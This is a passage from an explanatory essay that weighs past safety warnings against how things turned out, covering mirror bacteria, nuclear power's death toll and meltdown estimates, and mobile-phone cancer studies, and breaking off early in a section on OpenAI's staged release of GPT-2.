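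Later research on dangerous viruses does not involve K-12 either. In 2011 two groups altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between ferrets through the air, and Pollack and Cobb report that 40 virologists then agreed to a 60-day pause. In 2016 Canadian scientists rebuilt horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, which suggested that somebody could rebuild smallpox too. K-12 was safe because it was bad at living in people, but these researchers start with organisms that are good at it or try to make them better. The safety record of recombinant DNA is therefore little guide to the risks of such work.

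A newer warning concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many biological molecules could come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but life uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would have all of them reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards such a cell, warned in *Science* that it might cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to respond, and the viruses and other predators that control ordinary bacteria would probably be ineffective against it. To the objection that a mirror bacterium would starve for lack of food in the right form, the scientists answered that some nutrients have no mirror form and that an engineer could adapt the cell to eat others. They thought building one would take at least ten years,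 and asked that nobody try unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe.

The alarm about mirror bacteria, like the one in 1974, came from builders and rested on theory. But the kind of evidence that reassured people about K-12, such as feeding it to volunteers, can't be gathered without first making a mirror bacterium, and if the warning is right, the harm might have no limit. The warning is also much narrower than the early fears about recombinant DNA. It concerns one kind of organism that nobody needs for current research, and the scientists who raised it did not ask for a halt to work on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

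In February 2025 scientists returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the first meeting. This time the organisers put biological weapons on the programme.

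## Nuclear power and its death toll

Nuclear power, unlike recombinant DNA research, has had public disasters. Reactors at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and at Fukushima in Japan in 2011 spread radioactive material over the surrounding area. Nuclear power's builders argue that producing the same electricity from coal or gas would have killed far more people, and that the critics who slowed nuclear power left people breathing smoke.

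Some of the critics' claims were wild. In 1970 the television journalist Edwin Newman passed on a forecast that waste heat from power stations might boil American rivers by the end of the decade, according to a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Two of the serious claims were specific enough to check. One was that the radiation American rules allowed reactors to release could cause thousands of cancers a year. The other was that severe accidents were more likely than the builders said.

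### Cancer from permitted doses

In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power in the United States and regulated it. Reactors release small amounts of radioactive gas and liquid in ordinary operation, and federal guidelines allowed the population an average dose of 0.17 rem a year. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and natural radiation gives people in most places roughly 0.05 to 0.2 rem a year. In October 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at an AEC-funded laboratory in Livermore, California, estimated how many cancers would follow if every American received the full 0.17 rem. Calabrese, in *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy*, reconstructs their sum:

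*0.17 rem a year × 30 years ≈ 5 rem*

*5 rem × 1% more cancer per rem = 5% more cancer*

*5% of 280 cases per 100,000 people = 14 more cases per 100,000 each year*

That came to 14,000 cases a year among Americans over 30. They added 2,000 because young children might be more sensitive, and soon doubled the total to 32,000 by assuming that each rem did twice as much harm.

The AEC's scientists had two main objections. First, Gofman and Tamplin had relied on data from people who received large doses, often all at once, and there were strong signs that the same dose does less harm when it arrives slowly. Second, the whole country could not receive anything like the permitted dose, because the limits applied at a plant's boundary, where the AEC assumed that somebody stood outdoors all day, every day of the year. In 1968 most plants also released less than 3% of the radioactivity they were allowed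 in liquids and less than 1% of what they were allowed in gases, according to a shorter history from the NRC.

Gofman and Tamplin accepted this second point and said in their paper that the population had received nowhere near 0.17 rem a year from atomic energy. By their arithmetic, 1% of that dose would cause 1% of the cancers, or 160 a year, and only if everyone in the country received it.

Their original claim therefore depended on a condition that never came close to being met. Gofman's later public statements were easier to test. In March 1970 he predicted that the AEC would soon relax its limits and that cancer would rise by 30% as a result. In June 1971 the AEC instead proposed cutting permitted releases by a factor of about 100.

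It is less clear whether Gofman and Tamplin had exaggerated the harm done by each rem. The dispute led the government to commission a review, the National Academy of Sciences' *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (1972). The review estimated that the same 5 rem over 30 years would most likely cause about 6,000 cancer deaths a year, within a range of 3,000 to 15,000. Gofman and Tamplin had counted cancer cases, many of which are not fatal, so their first estimate was not far outside this range. Calabrese notes that expert groups a decade later put the risk about ten times lower than Gofman and Tamplin had.

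The AEC's scientists had good reasons to reject the claim that reactors in normal use would kill thousands of people a year. They had weaker reasons for saying in their rebuttal that there was no case for revising the limits. The AEC's own regulatory staff were already arguing internally for a bigger cut than the tenfold one Gofman and Tamplin had first asked for, though the scientists seem not to have known this.

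### The assumption about small doses

Both sides were arguing about what radiation does at doses too small for anyone to see the effect directly. Gofman and Tamplin used the *linear no-threshold* assumption, which regulators later adopted. It holds that every bit of radiation adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size, however small it is. The number of deaths then depends only on the total dose, added up over everyone who received any:

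*expected cancer deaths = collective dose × risk per unit of dose*

Radiation doses are usually measured in sieverts, each equal to 100 rem. If the risk is 0.1 fatal cancers per sievert, a dose of one sievert to each of a thousand people will cause about 100 extra deaths. A thousandth of a sievert to each of a million people will cause the same number, although that dose is no more than a person receives from natural radiation in a year or so.

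This matters a lot for Chernobyl because the fallout gave very small doses to a very large number of people. The Ecologist's *Chernobyl*, an article by a critic of the industry, multiplies a collective dose of 600,000 person-sieverts by a risk of 0.1 per sievert to get 60,000 deaths. Most of those deaths never happened if small doses are harmless.

Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?* gives reasons to doubt the high projections. The United Nations committee on radiation found no persuasive evidence of health effects in the general population other than thyroid cancer in people exposed as children. One study of Ukraine found that cancer rates were no higher near the plant than further away. But a real effect could easily go undetected. If a fifth of 600,000 people would have died of cancer anyway, 4,000 more deaths would raise the total of 120,000 by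 only about 3%, less than the differences that smoking or better screening can produce.

Workers in the nuclear industry offer a better test, since their employers have measured their doses for decades. In 2023 the INWORKS study of workers in France, Britain and the United States reported that deaths from solid cancers rose with accumulated dose, even within the low-dose range. This is evidence against a threshold high enough to make the Chernobyl projections meaningless. The study does not show whether the still smaller doses that most Europeans received in 1986 also raise cancer deaths, and it provides no direct evidence about children.

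### Deaths per terawatt-hour

Researchers can compare energy sources fairly by dividing the deaths each one causes by the electricity it produces. The usual unit is the terawatt-hour (TWh), about what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* gives about 25 deaths per TWh for coal, 18 for oil, 3 for gas, 1.3 for hydropower, 0.04 for wind, 0.03 for nuclear and 0.02 for solar. At these rates, supplying 150,000 people with electricity would cause about 25 deaths a year using coal and one every 33 years using nuclear power.

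The coal, oil and gas figures come from a 2007 paper by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson, who estimated deaths from accidents and air pollution at European power stations. The wind and solar figures come from a database of accidents between 1990 and 2013, which covered only reports available in English. Our World in Data's *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026) still relies on these sources. The differences between nuclear, wind and solar are too small to mean much with data this rough.

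The nuclear figure is the sum of 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, divided by the 96,876 TWh that the world's reactors produced from 1965 to 2021. The disputed number is the Chernobyl death toll.

Thirty people died there at the time or within weeks, two in the explosion and 28 from radiation sickness. Another 19 survivors of radiation sickness had died by 2006, most of them from causes with no clear link to radiation. Children also drank contaminated milk, and the UN committee attributed about a quarter of 19,233 later thyroid cancers, or 4,808 cases, to the accident. Only 15 patients had died by 2005, but a fatality rate of 2–8% would eventually mean between 96 and 385 deaths. Adding these groups at the high end gives the 433.

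Industry sources use a lower number. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Essentials* counts 46 deaths so far at Chernobyl and none at Fukushima. Projections based on the linear assumption are much higher. The best known, about 4,000, consists mostly of 3,940 expected cancer deaths among 600,000 emergency workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas, according to Hong Kong Observatory's *How many people died and how many more are likely to die*. Including people who lived further away and received less radiation raises the total. Some reports from the 2000s put it between 16,000 and 60,000, and PRI (2011) gives an estimate of 27,000 from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that has long criticised the industry.

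The table shows what each choice does to the death rate if the Fukushima toll stays the same.

| Deaths from Chernobyl | Total with Fukushima | Deaths per TWh |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2,344 | 0.02 |
| 433 | 2,747 | 0.03 |
| 4,000 | 6,314 | 0.07 |
| 16,000 | 18,314 | 0.19 |
| 27,000 | 29,314 | 0.30 |
| 60,000 | 62,314 | 0.64 |

Even under the highest projection, nuclear power's death rate is less than a quarter of that for gas and about a fortieth of that for coal. Reactors would have had to kill about 290,000 people by 2021 to match gas, and about 2.4 million to match coal. The coal rate is probably too low, because it is based on European power stations, which have good pollution controls. Our World in Data thinks the world average could be four to nine times higher.

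However, comparing 30 or 46 deaths at Chernobyl with 25 per TWh for coal mixes identified deaths with estimated ones. Researchers can't identify the individuals killed by a coal plant or the Ukrainians who got cancer from fallout, so they estimate both from exposure and risk. The projections in the lower rows of the table therefore make the fairer comparison, and nuclear power still does well.

### Fukushima's evacuation

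Radiation has killed very few people at Fukushima. The Japanese government has attributed one death to it, a worker who had lung cancer. The other 2,313 deaths in the official count resulted from the evacuation, in which more than 160,000 people left their homes. Many spent months in crowded gyms and schools, and some frail patients lost their regular care. These deaths are hard to separate from the effects of the earthquake and tsunami that had just devastated the region.

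Deaths from the Fukushima evacuation make up 84% of those behind the standard figure for nuclear power. Excluding them lowers the figure from 0.03 deaths per TWh to less than 0.005. Some defenders of nuclear power would exclude them because they attribute these deaths to fear rather than radiation, but officials had to decide while the reactors were still out of control. Nobody knows how many people radiation would have killed if everyone had stayed, which is another example of the preparedness paradox. Many specialists, however, think the evacuation was larger than it needed to be.

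Chernobyl shows what can happen when the authorities do too little. The Soviet government took at least three days to admit the accident, and in that time children kept drinking contaminated milk. An early warning could have prevented many of the thyroid cancers.

### How likely a meltdown was

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so it can melt if the cooling water escapes. Early American builders were confident that the thick containment building around the reactor would hold the radioactivity even if the fuel melted. As reactors grew, the AEC's own safety advisers began to doubt this, and in 1967 a task force confirmed that molten fuel might get through the containment. Safety now depended on emergency cooling systems, which were meant to flood the core with water but which almost nobody had tested.

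In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho ran tests with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a real reactor. Steam pressure blocked the emergency cooling water, and about 90% of it ran out through the break that had drained the core. The model differed from a power plant in many ways, so the result did not prove that real systems would fail. But nobody had predicted it, which cast doubt on the methods behind engineers' other predictions.

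The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, and rushed out interim rules. Its director of regulation, Harold Price, told reporters in June 1971 that he was confident the rules would make emergency cooling work well enough. The Union of Concerned Scientists called the rules vague and meaningless, and scientists in the AEC's own laboratories shared some of the group's doubts. The public hearings that followed lasted 135 days and led to small but important changes to the rules.

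The AEC also asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability of a severe accident. His team drew "fault trees", which start from a disaster and work backwards through every combination of failures that could lead to it. The final report, published in October 1975, concluded that the risk from reactors was very small compared with the risks from fires, dam failures, air crashes and other familiar dangers.

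Here, as in the safety arguments for colliders, multiplying the probabilities of separate failures understates the risk if one event can cause several failures at once. Seven months before Rasmussen's report appeared, a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation on electrical cables while using a lighted candle to look for air leaks. The fire nearly disabled all the safety equipment for one of the reactors. Critics said that Rasmussen had missed many of the ways an accident could happen, and that his data did not support the comparisons in the report's summary. In January 1979 the NRC, which had taken over regulation from the AEC, withdrew its full endorsement of the summary.

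Ten weeks later a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let the cooling water escape. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and turned it down to a trickle. About half the core melted. The accident killed no one directly, and later studies found no clear link between it and long-term illness.

Since then the core at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima have melted, bringing the total to five. Reactors had produced 96,876 TWh by 2021, which equals about 11,000 years of output from a one-gigawatt reactor at full power, or roughly one meltdown for every 2,200 such years. Most reactors have been smaller or have run for only part of the year, so the rate per calendar year of operation is lower, perhaps by half. An estimate much below one in 10,000 per reactor-year is hard to reconcile with this record.

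Defenders of the early estimates object to this way of counting because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. It may be fairer to count three accidents than five meltdowns, and with so few accidents the true rate could easily be half or double the observed one. Rasmussen's team was also studying American reactors. Chernobyl's reactor had no containment building, and its power rose as its cooling water turned to steam, whereas the reaction in Fukushima's reactors slowed as they heated up. Counting only American power stations of the type the team studied leaves one meltdown, which hurt hardly anyone.

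These are good reasons not to read much into the exact rate, but they are a weaker defense of the builders' method. A tsunami that disables three reactors at once is the kind of shared failure that critics had complained about, and Three Mile Island began with a modest fault and confused operators. The critics were right that the builders understood accidents less well than they claimed, though any who thought a typical meltdown would kill tens of thousands of people were wrong.

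An average death rate can also hide the risk of rare disasters. Hydropower has caused about 176,000 deaths since 1965, and 171,000 of them followed the failure of a single Chinese dam, Banqiao, in 1975. Without that failure, hydropower would look as safe as wind. An engineer who calculated the average in 1974 would have missed nearly all of the danger. A nuclear accident as deadly as Banqiao would raise the nuclear rate to about 1.8 deaths per TWh, which is still below gas but doesn't reflect how much worse the harm would be for people living nearby.

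### The cost of heeding the critics

If coal had generated all the electricity that reactors produced up to 2021, it would have killed about 2.4 million people at the European death rate for coal power. In 2013, the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen published a more careful calculation and also concluded that nuclear power had prevented many times more deaths than it had caused. The number of deaths prevented depends on what would have replaced the reactors. By the first calculation, gas would have killed about 290,000 people, while wind or solar would have killed about as many as nuclear power did.

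Germany began closing its reactors early after Fukushima. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha found that coal power and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and that the greatest harm came from additional deaths due to air pollution. A large reactor produces about 8 TWh a year, so replacing one with coal would kill around 200 people a year at the European death rate for coal power. The fear of nuclear power did harm in this case, although Germany could have avoided most of it by closing its coal plants first.

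The critics' effect on construction elsewhere is harder to judge. In Scientific American's *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, David Ropeik argues that opponents caused legal obstacles and delays that made reactors too expensive, and that Three Mile Island then pushed America and other countries towards coal. Others put more weight on economics. After the oil shock of 1973, American demand for electricity grew much more slowly than utilities had expected, and rising interest rates added to the cost of plants that take many years to build. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, and Ropeik himself says that nuclear power was already uncompetitive by then.

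The two explanations are hard to separate because safety rules cost money, and some were worth it. Utilities resisted building cooling towers to protect rivers from waste heat, then found that lawsuits and delays cost more than the towers. Critics also helped bring about tighter limits on releases, better rules for emergency cooling, and a regulator that no longer had to promote the industry. In 1972 the AEC had to abandon a plan to bury waste in a Kansas salt mine after the state geologist and others raised concerns about the site that proved well founded. The low death rate of American reactors partly reflects the critics' influence, but nobody has run the same reactors without the rules to measure their effect.

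Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the AEC in the 1960s, made the builders' best argument when he said that nuclear power looked like "Mr. Clean" next to coal. He was right by a wide margin on deaths per unit of electricity. The builders had less basis for their confidence about accidents. When Price vouched for emergency cooling in 1971, the most relevant experiments had just failed, so he was lucky that the system later started up properly at Three Mile Island. The case for nuclear power over coal did not depend on dismissing such warnings, because a utility could have accepted every serious complaint about reactor safety, paid for the repairs, and still had good reason to choose uranium.

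## Mobile phones, 5G and cancer

In January 1993 David Reynard, a Florida man whose wife had died of a brain tumour, went on the American television programme *Larry King Live* and blamed her mobile phone. Phone companies' shares fell. Manufacturers replied that decades of research on radio waves had shown their phones to be safe, and their trade association promised to pay for more research.

Reynard had very little evidence. In "Fear of Phoning", a science column in *Reason*, the journalist Michael Fumento pointed out that brain tumours take many years to develop, while Reynard's wife had symptoms within months of starting to use the phone. Roughly six in every 100,000 Americans get brain cancer each year, so of the about 10 million who had mobile phones, about 600 a year would have got it anyway.

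The manufacturers' general claim is harder to defend, because hardly anyone had used a mobile phone for ten years. Even the first studies of users, which came later, covered short periods. *The Controversy about a Possible Relationship between Mobile Phone Use and Cancer* lists one of 133,423 people who had used hand-held phones for about two years on average. Two of them died of brain tumours. A study like that can't detect a cancer that takes decades to appear.

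### What radio waves can do to a cell

Radio waves, light and X-rays all deliver energy in packets called photons, and the energy of each photon depends only on the wave's frequency. Many 5G networks use a frequency of about 3.5 gigahertz (GHz), or 3.5 billion cycles a second. Multiplying this by Planck's constant gives the energy of one photon in electronvolts (eV):

*4.14 × 10⁻¹⁵ eV-seconds × 3.5 × 10⁹ per second ≈ 0.0000145 eV*

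Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes about 3.6 electronvolts, roughly 250,000 times the energy of a photon in a 3.5 GHz 5G signal. A stronger signal contains more photons, but each carries the same energy. At body temperature, molecules already collide with nearly 2,000 times that energy. X-ray photons carry thousands of electronvolts and can break DNA, which is how they cause cancer.

Radio waves can heat tissue, because their electric field pushes water molecules back and forth. Safety limits therefore restrict the specific absorption rate (SAR), the power the body absorbs per kilogram. In the United States, a phone may deliver at most 1.6 watts per kilogram (W/kg), averaged over any gram of tissue. The international limit for the public's whole-body exposure is 0.08 W/kg, a fiftieth of the level at which experts expect harm from heating.

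The photon argument rules out only one route to cancer, the direct breaking of DNA. Oestrogen, for example, promotes some breast cancers by making cells divide. If radio waves had a comparable effect on cells, they might speed up a tumour's growth without breaking any bonds. Nobody has established such an effect, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took the possibility seriously enough to request a large animal study in 1999. According to *U.S. policy on wireless technologies and public health protection*, the FDA explained that the exposure limits were "based entirely on protection from acute injury" caused by heat. So physics made cancer from phones unlikely, but only studies of users could show whether it was happening.

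### Asking patients about their phones

The largest study of patients, Interphone, covered 13 countries and published its main results in 2010. Researchers asked 2,708 people with glioma, the most common brain cancer, how they had used mobile phones, and asked similar people without a tumour the same questions. They reported the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means that phone use was equally common in both groups, and a higher ratio means that it was more common among the patients.

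Regular users had an odds ratio for brain cancer of 0.81. A more likely explanation than a protective effect is that healthy people who did not use phones were less willing to take part, which made phone use look too common among healthy people. The tenth of users who had talked the most, for at least 1,640 hours in total (about 27 minutes a day for ten years), had an odds ratio of 1.40, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.03 to 1.89. Heavy users' tumours also tended to be near the ear and on the side where they said they held the phone.

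This pattern depends on people's memories of their calls, which may be inaccurate. Someone with a brain tumour has a strong reason to search the past for a cause, and some people in the top group reported implausibly long hours. When researchers compared some of the answers with phone companies' records, they found that patients overestimated their use more the further back they went, while healthy people did not. This recall bias could raise the odds ratio even if phones were harmless.

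*Ecological Analysis of Spatiotemporal Patterns in Brain Tumor Incidence* defends the questionnaires by arguing, correctly, that random mistakes about phone use would tend to hide a real risk, but the patients' mistakes were skewed. The critics have a better point about the 0.81. If poor participation lowered every odds ratio by a fifth, the real one for the heaviest users could be higher than 1.40. Interphone has biases in both directions, and its data alone can't show which was larger.

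Lennart Hardell's group in Sweden found higher risks. *Cellular Phone Use and Risk of Tumors* lists a 2006 study by the group that compared 317 brain cancer patients with 692 healthy people and found an odds ratio of 1.9 for users of digital phones. Two earlier studies by the group had found ratios of about 1. All three studies relied on people's memories of phone use.

### Following users before they fall ill

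A cohort study avoids recall bias by recording phone use first and waiting to see who gets cancer. Danish researchers identified 420,095 people who had taken out a mobile phone subscription between 1982 and 1995, and looked them up in the national cancer register. By 2006 these people had developed brain tumours at about the same rate as other Danes. In a 2011 update, men who had subscribed for at least ten years had a relative risk of glioma of 1.04, with a confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.26. But the researchers had to leave out company subscriptions, so some of the heaviest early users ended up in the comparison group, which would have made any real risk look smaller.

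The Million Women Study asked British women about their phone use. Its first report, in 2013, found more acoustic neuromas, benign tumours on the nerve between the ear and the brain, among long-term users. That association later disappeared. By 2022 researchers had followed 776,156 women for 14 years, and users were no more likely than non-users to develop a brain tumour of any kind (relative risk 0.97, confidence interval 0.90 to 1.04). But most of these women made few calls, so the study provides little evidence about very heavy use.

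COSMOS, which published its brain tumour results in 2024, was designed to fill that gap. It followed 264,574 people in five European countries and used phone companies' records to correct their reported phone use. The heaviest tenth of users had a relative risk of glioma of 1.07. This is reassuring, but only 149 people in the study developed glioma, so the confidence interval is wide, from 0.62 to 1.86, and Interphone's estimate of 1.40 lies well inside it. COSMOS therefore used a better method and did not confirm Interphone's result, but it was too small to refute it.

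The World Health Organization (WHO) commissioned a review of all the human studies. *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk* (Lagorio, Blettner and colleagues, 2021) set out the review's methods in advance, which made it harder to choose methods that favoured a particular answer. Ken Karipidis of Australia's radiation protection agency, ARPANSA, led the review, which was completed in 2024. It covered 63 papers, found no increase in risk with longer or heavier phone use, and gave a combined relative risk of glioma of 1.01, with an interval of 0.89 to 1.13. Even a 13% increase, the top of that interval, would add fewer than one case a year per 100,000 people.

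Cancer registers provide a separate check, because most adults now have a phone. If Interphone's 40% increase were real but applied to only a tenth of adults, total glioma cases would rise by 4%, which would be easy to miss. But 1,640 hours of calls is no longer unusual. If half of all adults had passed that mark, cases should eventually rise by 20%. ARPANSA reports no increase in brain cancer in Australia over 20 years of rapidly growing mobile phone use (Pappas, *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields*).

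The registers can rule out large risks more reliably than small ones. In 2012 the epidemiologist Mark Little and colleagues found that Hardell's estimates implied many more American gliomas than had occurred, while Interphone's smaller risk could still fit the data. In England the recorded rate of glioblastoma, the deadliest glioma, roughly doubled between 1995 and 2015. Better scans probably explain part of the increase, since doctors can now identify the type of tumours they once recorded only vaguely.

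Some tumours may also take longer to appear than anyone has used a mobile phone. Kundi and Hutter (2026), in *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies on the Relationship Between Mobile Phone Use*, put the delay for brain tumours at around 30 years. They argue that phones could hardly have started the tumours in the existing studies, but might have made hidden ones grow faster. If so, doctors should find these tumours earlier in life, and the effect should appear fairly soon after people start using phones. The cohort studies are well suited to detecting this effect and have found little sign of it. They are less informative about tumours that phones might start but that take three decades to grow.

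### "Possibly carcinogenic"

In May 2011 the WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified radio waves as "possibly carcinogenic to humans" (Group 2B). *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure to RF/microwave radiation* explains that this was the third of five categories, below "carcinogenic" and "probably carcinogenic". IARC based this decision on limited evidence in humans for glioma and acoustic neuroma (IARC, 2024). "Limited" means that a causal link is credible but that chance or bias could also explain the findings.

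The categories rank the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer, not how many cancers it causes. Group 2B reasonably described the evidence in 2011, when Interphone was new and COSMOS had no results, but it was never a finding that phones cause cancer. The lowest category, "probably not carcinogenic", was almost impossible to reach. Hansen and Tickner, who classed phones as undecided, noted that IARC had put only one substance there.

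### The rat experiments

The animal study that the FDA requested took almost twenty years. The US National Toxicology Program (NTP) exposed rats to phone signals for a total of about nine hours a day over two years, beginning before birth, at whole-body doses of 1.5, 3 and 6 W/kg. At the highest dose of CDMA, a type of phone signal, 6 of 90 male rats developed malignant schwannomas (tumours of the cells that wrap nerves) in the heart, compared with none of the 90 unexposed males. In 2018 the NTP called this "clear evidence" of cancer in male rats. It also linked gliomas in the males to the exposure, but *Evaluation of the genotoxicity of cell phone radiofrequency radiation* describes the results in females and in mice as equivocal.

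The unexposed males were an unusual comparison group. *Controversy in Electromagnetic Safety* reports that only 28% of them survived to the end, against 50% to 68% of exposed males, so the exposed rats had more time to develop tumours. In earlier NTP experiments, about 1.3% of unexposed males had heart schwannomas, which would be roughly one rat in 90. Six cases among exposed rats are much weaker evidence when compared with one unexposed case than with none. One of the study's reviewers raised this problem, according to *Are Exposures to Multiple Frequencies the Key to Future Radiofrequency Research?*.

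The highest dose was also 75 times the whole-body limit for the public. The gap is smaller for a phone user's head, because a phone may legally deliver 1.6 W/kg to the nearest gram of tissue, slightly more than the lowest dose in the experiment. But the rats absorbed their dose throughout their bodies, and for far longer each day than most people hold a phone to their ear.

Italy's Ramazzini Institute supported the NTP's result. *Risks to Health and Well-Being From Radio-Frequency Radiation Emitted by Cell Phones* reports that the institute's doses were 60 to 6,000 times lower than the NTP's, yet male rats given the highest dose had significantly more heart schwannomas than unexposed rats. The critics' best evidence is that two laboratories found the same rare tumour. However, only about 1.4% of the institute's male rats at the highest dose had the tumour, close to the usual rate in the NTP's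 unexposed rats.

Meike Mevissen of the University of Bern led the WHO-commissioned review of cancer in animals, published in April 2025. Her team rated the evidence for gliomas and malignant heart schwannomas in rats as high-certainty. ARPANSA objects in *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer* (2026) that the team relied heavily on two experiments, especially the NTP's, without fully allowing for their weaknesses. Mevissen's team judged the available studies too different to combine, but Pinto, Ardoino and colleagues combined 23 animal studies in *In Vivo Studies on Radiofrequency (100 kHz–300 GHz) Electromagnetic Field Exposure* (2023) and rated the evidence for a link with cancer as low or inadequate.

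The dispute became bitter. Microwave News' *Systematic Review Pointing to Cancer Risk Downloaded Some 28,000 Times in 2025* (2026) reports that staff of the German radiation protection office and a group led by Karipidis published critical commentaries, and that Mevissen's team replied to both. Mevissen also told a Swiss journalist that the WHO had tried to manipulate her team's work. Karipidis is vice chair of the commission that writes the international exposure limits, and some of Mevissen's supporters belong to a group set up to oppose that commission. Both sides had taken positions before the results of the newest experiments came out.

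### The Japanese–Korean repeat

Those experiments appeared in January 2026. Japanese and Korean teams used the NTP's strain of rat and a CDMA signal at 4 W/kg, with about 70 males in each group. The Japanese team, Imaida, Kawabe and colleagues (2026), in *The International Collaborative Animal Study of mobile phone radiofrequency radiation carcinogenicity*, found one heart schwannoma in each of three groups: 68 exposed rats, 70 "sham-exposed" rats kept in similar conditions with the signal off, and 70 rats in ordinary cages. They found one glioma in the exposed group, none in the sham group and two in the ordinary cages. The Korean team, in *The International Collaborative Animal Study of the carcinogenicity and genotoxicity*, likewise reported no significant change in tumours, and neither team found DNA damage.

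The Japanese results also show how much survival can distort a comparison. 65% of the exposed rats lived to the end, compared with 43% of the sham-exposed group. Seven exposed rats and one sham-exposed rat had one type of lymphoma, but this apparently significant difference disappeared when Imaida and colleagues adjusted for survival. They suggest that the exposed rats lived longer partly because they ate less.

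Joel Moskowitz, a public health researcher at Berkeley, told Microwave News that the Japanese study was too small to refute the NTP, and the arithmetic supports him. With the same type of signal, the NTP found heart schwannomas in 3 of 90 males at 3 W/kg and 6 of 90 at 6 W/kg. If the rate at 4 W/kg were about 4 in 90, 68 rats would have three tumours on average, but one or none nearly a fifth of the time. The teams had planned to combine their data, which would help, but neither paper explains what happened to that plan. The repeat makes the NTP's result less convincing, especially alongside the human studies, but it doesn't rule out a small effect in rats.

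### Reviews under way in late 2026

IARC's 2011 classification still stands. Microwave News' *IARC Will Soon Reassess RF Cancer Risk* reports that an advisory group urged a new review by 2024, but IARC never scheduled one. In 2024 another panel gave radio waves high priority but recommended holding the review no earlier than late 2027. In July IARC (2026) listed its next two meetings, on cannabis smoking this November and on lead and cadmium in October 2027. The WHO has not finished its own assessment either, according to Daily Excelsior's *No evidence mobile phones cause brain cancer*.

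In January the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced a study of phone radiation, and the FDA removed web pages that an HHS spokesman said contained "old conclusions". The National Cancer Institute, which is part of HHS, still holds that the evidence suggests phones do not cause cancer in people (HealthDay, *HHS Announces New Study of Cellphone Radiation and Health*, 2026). On 17 September HHS (2026) asked the public and experts for evidence, and Washington State Department of Health's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) lists 21 October as the date for comments.

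The request also invites stories from people who believe wireless devices have harmed them. Kenneth Foster, a bioengineer at the University of Pennsylvania, told Pappas that a health agency would normally review all the evidence systematically instead. His criticism is fair, because personal stories have the same weakness as Reynard's. Millions of people use phones, and some will fall ill whether or not phones contribute.

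### 5G

Commercial 5G networks began to spread in 2019, so nobody has used one for much more than seven years. The people in Interphone and the Danish study used older networks. The National Toxicology Program's *Cell Phone Radio Frequency Radiation* states that its equipment reproduced 2G and 3G signals, not 4G or 5G, and will not be used again.

Much of 5G runs at frequencies close to those of earlier networks, and there is no obvious reason a cell would respond differently to the newer signals, so the older evidence is a good guide for these bands. Some 5G networks also use much higher frequencies, around 26 GHz. Photons at these frequencies carry about 0.0001 eV, still tens of thousands of times too little to break a chemical bond. The waves penetrate only about a millimetre into the body and hardly reach the brain. Any effect would be more likely in the skin or eyes, so studies of brain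 tumours are the wrong test for these frequencies.

In 2021 Karipidis and colleagues reviewed 107 experiments on low-level radio waves above 6 GHz. They found no confirmed evidence of harm but judged many of the experiments to be of poor quality. Confidence that high-frequency 5G is safe therefore rests mostly on physics and on exposure limits that prevent heating. That is enough to reject claims that this kind of 5G is known to cause cancer, but it is weaker than the direct evidence now available for older phones.

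### Sound or lucky

In 1993 phone companies were right to reject Reynard's claim, and for sound reasons. The physics also justified telling customers that cancer was unlikely. But the manufacturers claimed that research had already shown phones to be safe, which they could not have known. Their dismissal of the long-term risk was partly lucky. The FDA still saw a gap in the evidence six years later, and as late as 2009 official reviews found too little information about people who had used phones for more than ten years.

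The phones also changed. The analogue phones of 1993 transmitted at up to about 0.6 watts, while the digital GSM phones that replaced them averaged at most about 0.25 watts. *The Controversy about a Possible Relationship between Mobile Phone Use and Cancer* lists one study with an odds ratio of 1.6 for analogue phones and 0.9 for digital ones, although people had used the analogue phones for only about two and a half years on average. Engineers made the change mainly to fit more calls into the network and save battery power, not in response to the warning. The change meant that hardly anyone spent decades using the kind of phone that manufacturers had called safe.

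## The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, had built GPT-2, a *language model* (a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word), and had decided not to publish the full version. In February 2019 critics accused OpenAI of claiming more danger than it could show, whereas the first phone manufacturers had overstated their evidence of safety. Most of the critics were AI researchers, so one builder had raised an alarm and other builders were mocking it.

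### What OpenAI said

GPT-2 learned from 8 million web pages. It had about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Given an opening sentence, it could continue in the same style for a page or more. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable, but it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

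*Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI was withholding the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications". OpenAI thought people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. It called the decision an experiment and said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It also knew that other researchers could copy the work, and hoped the delay would give people time to discuss what to do.

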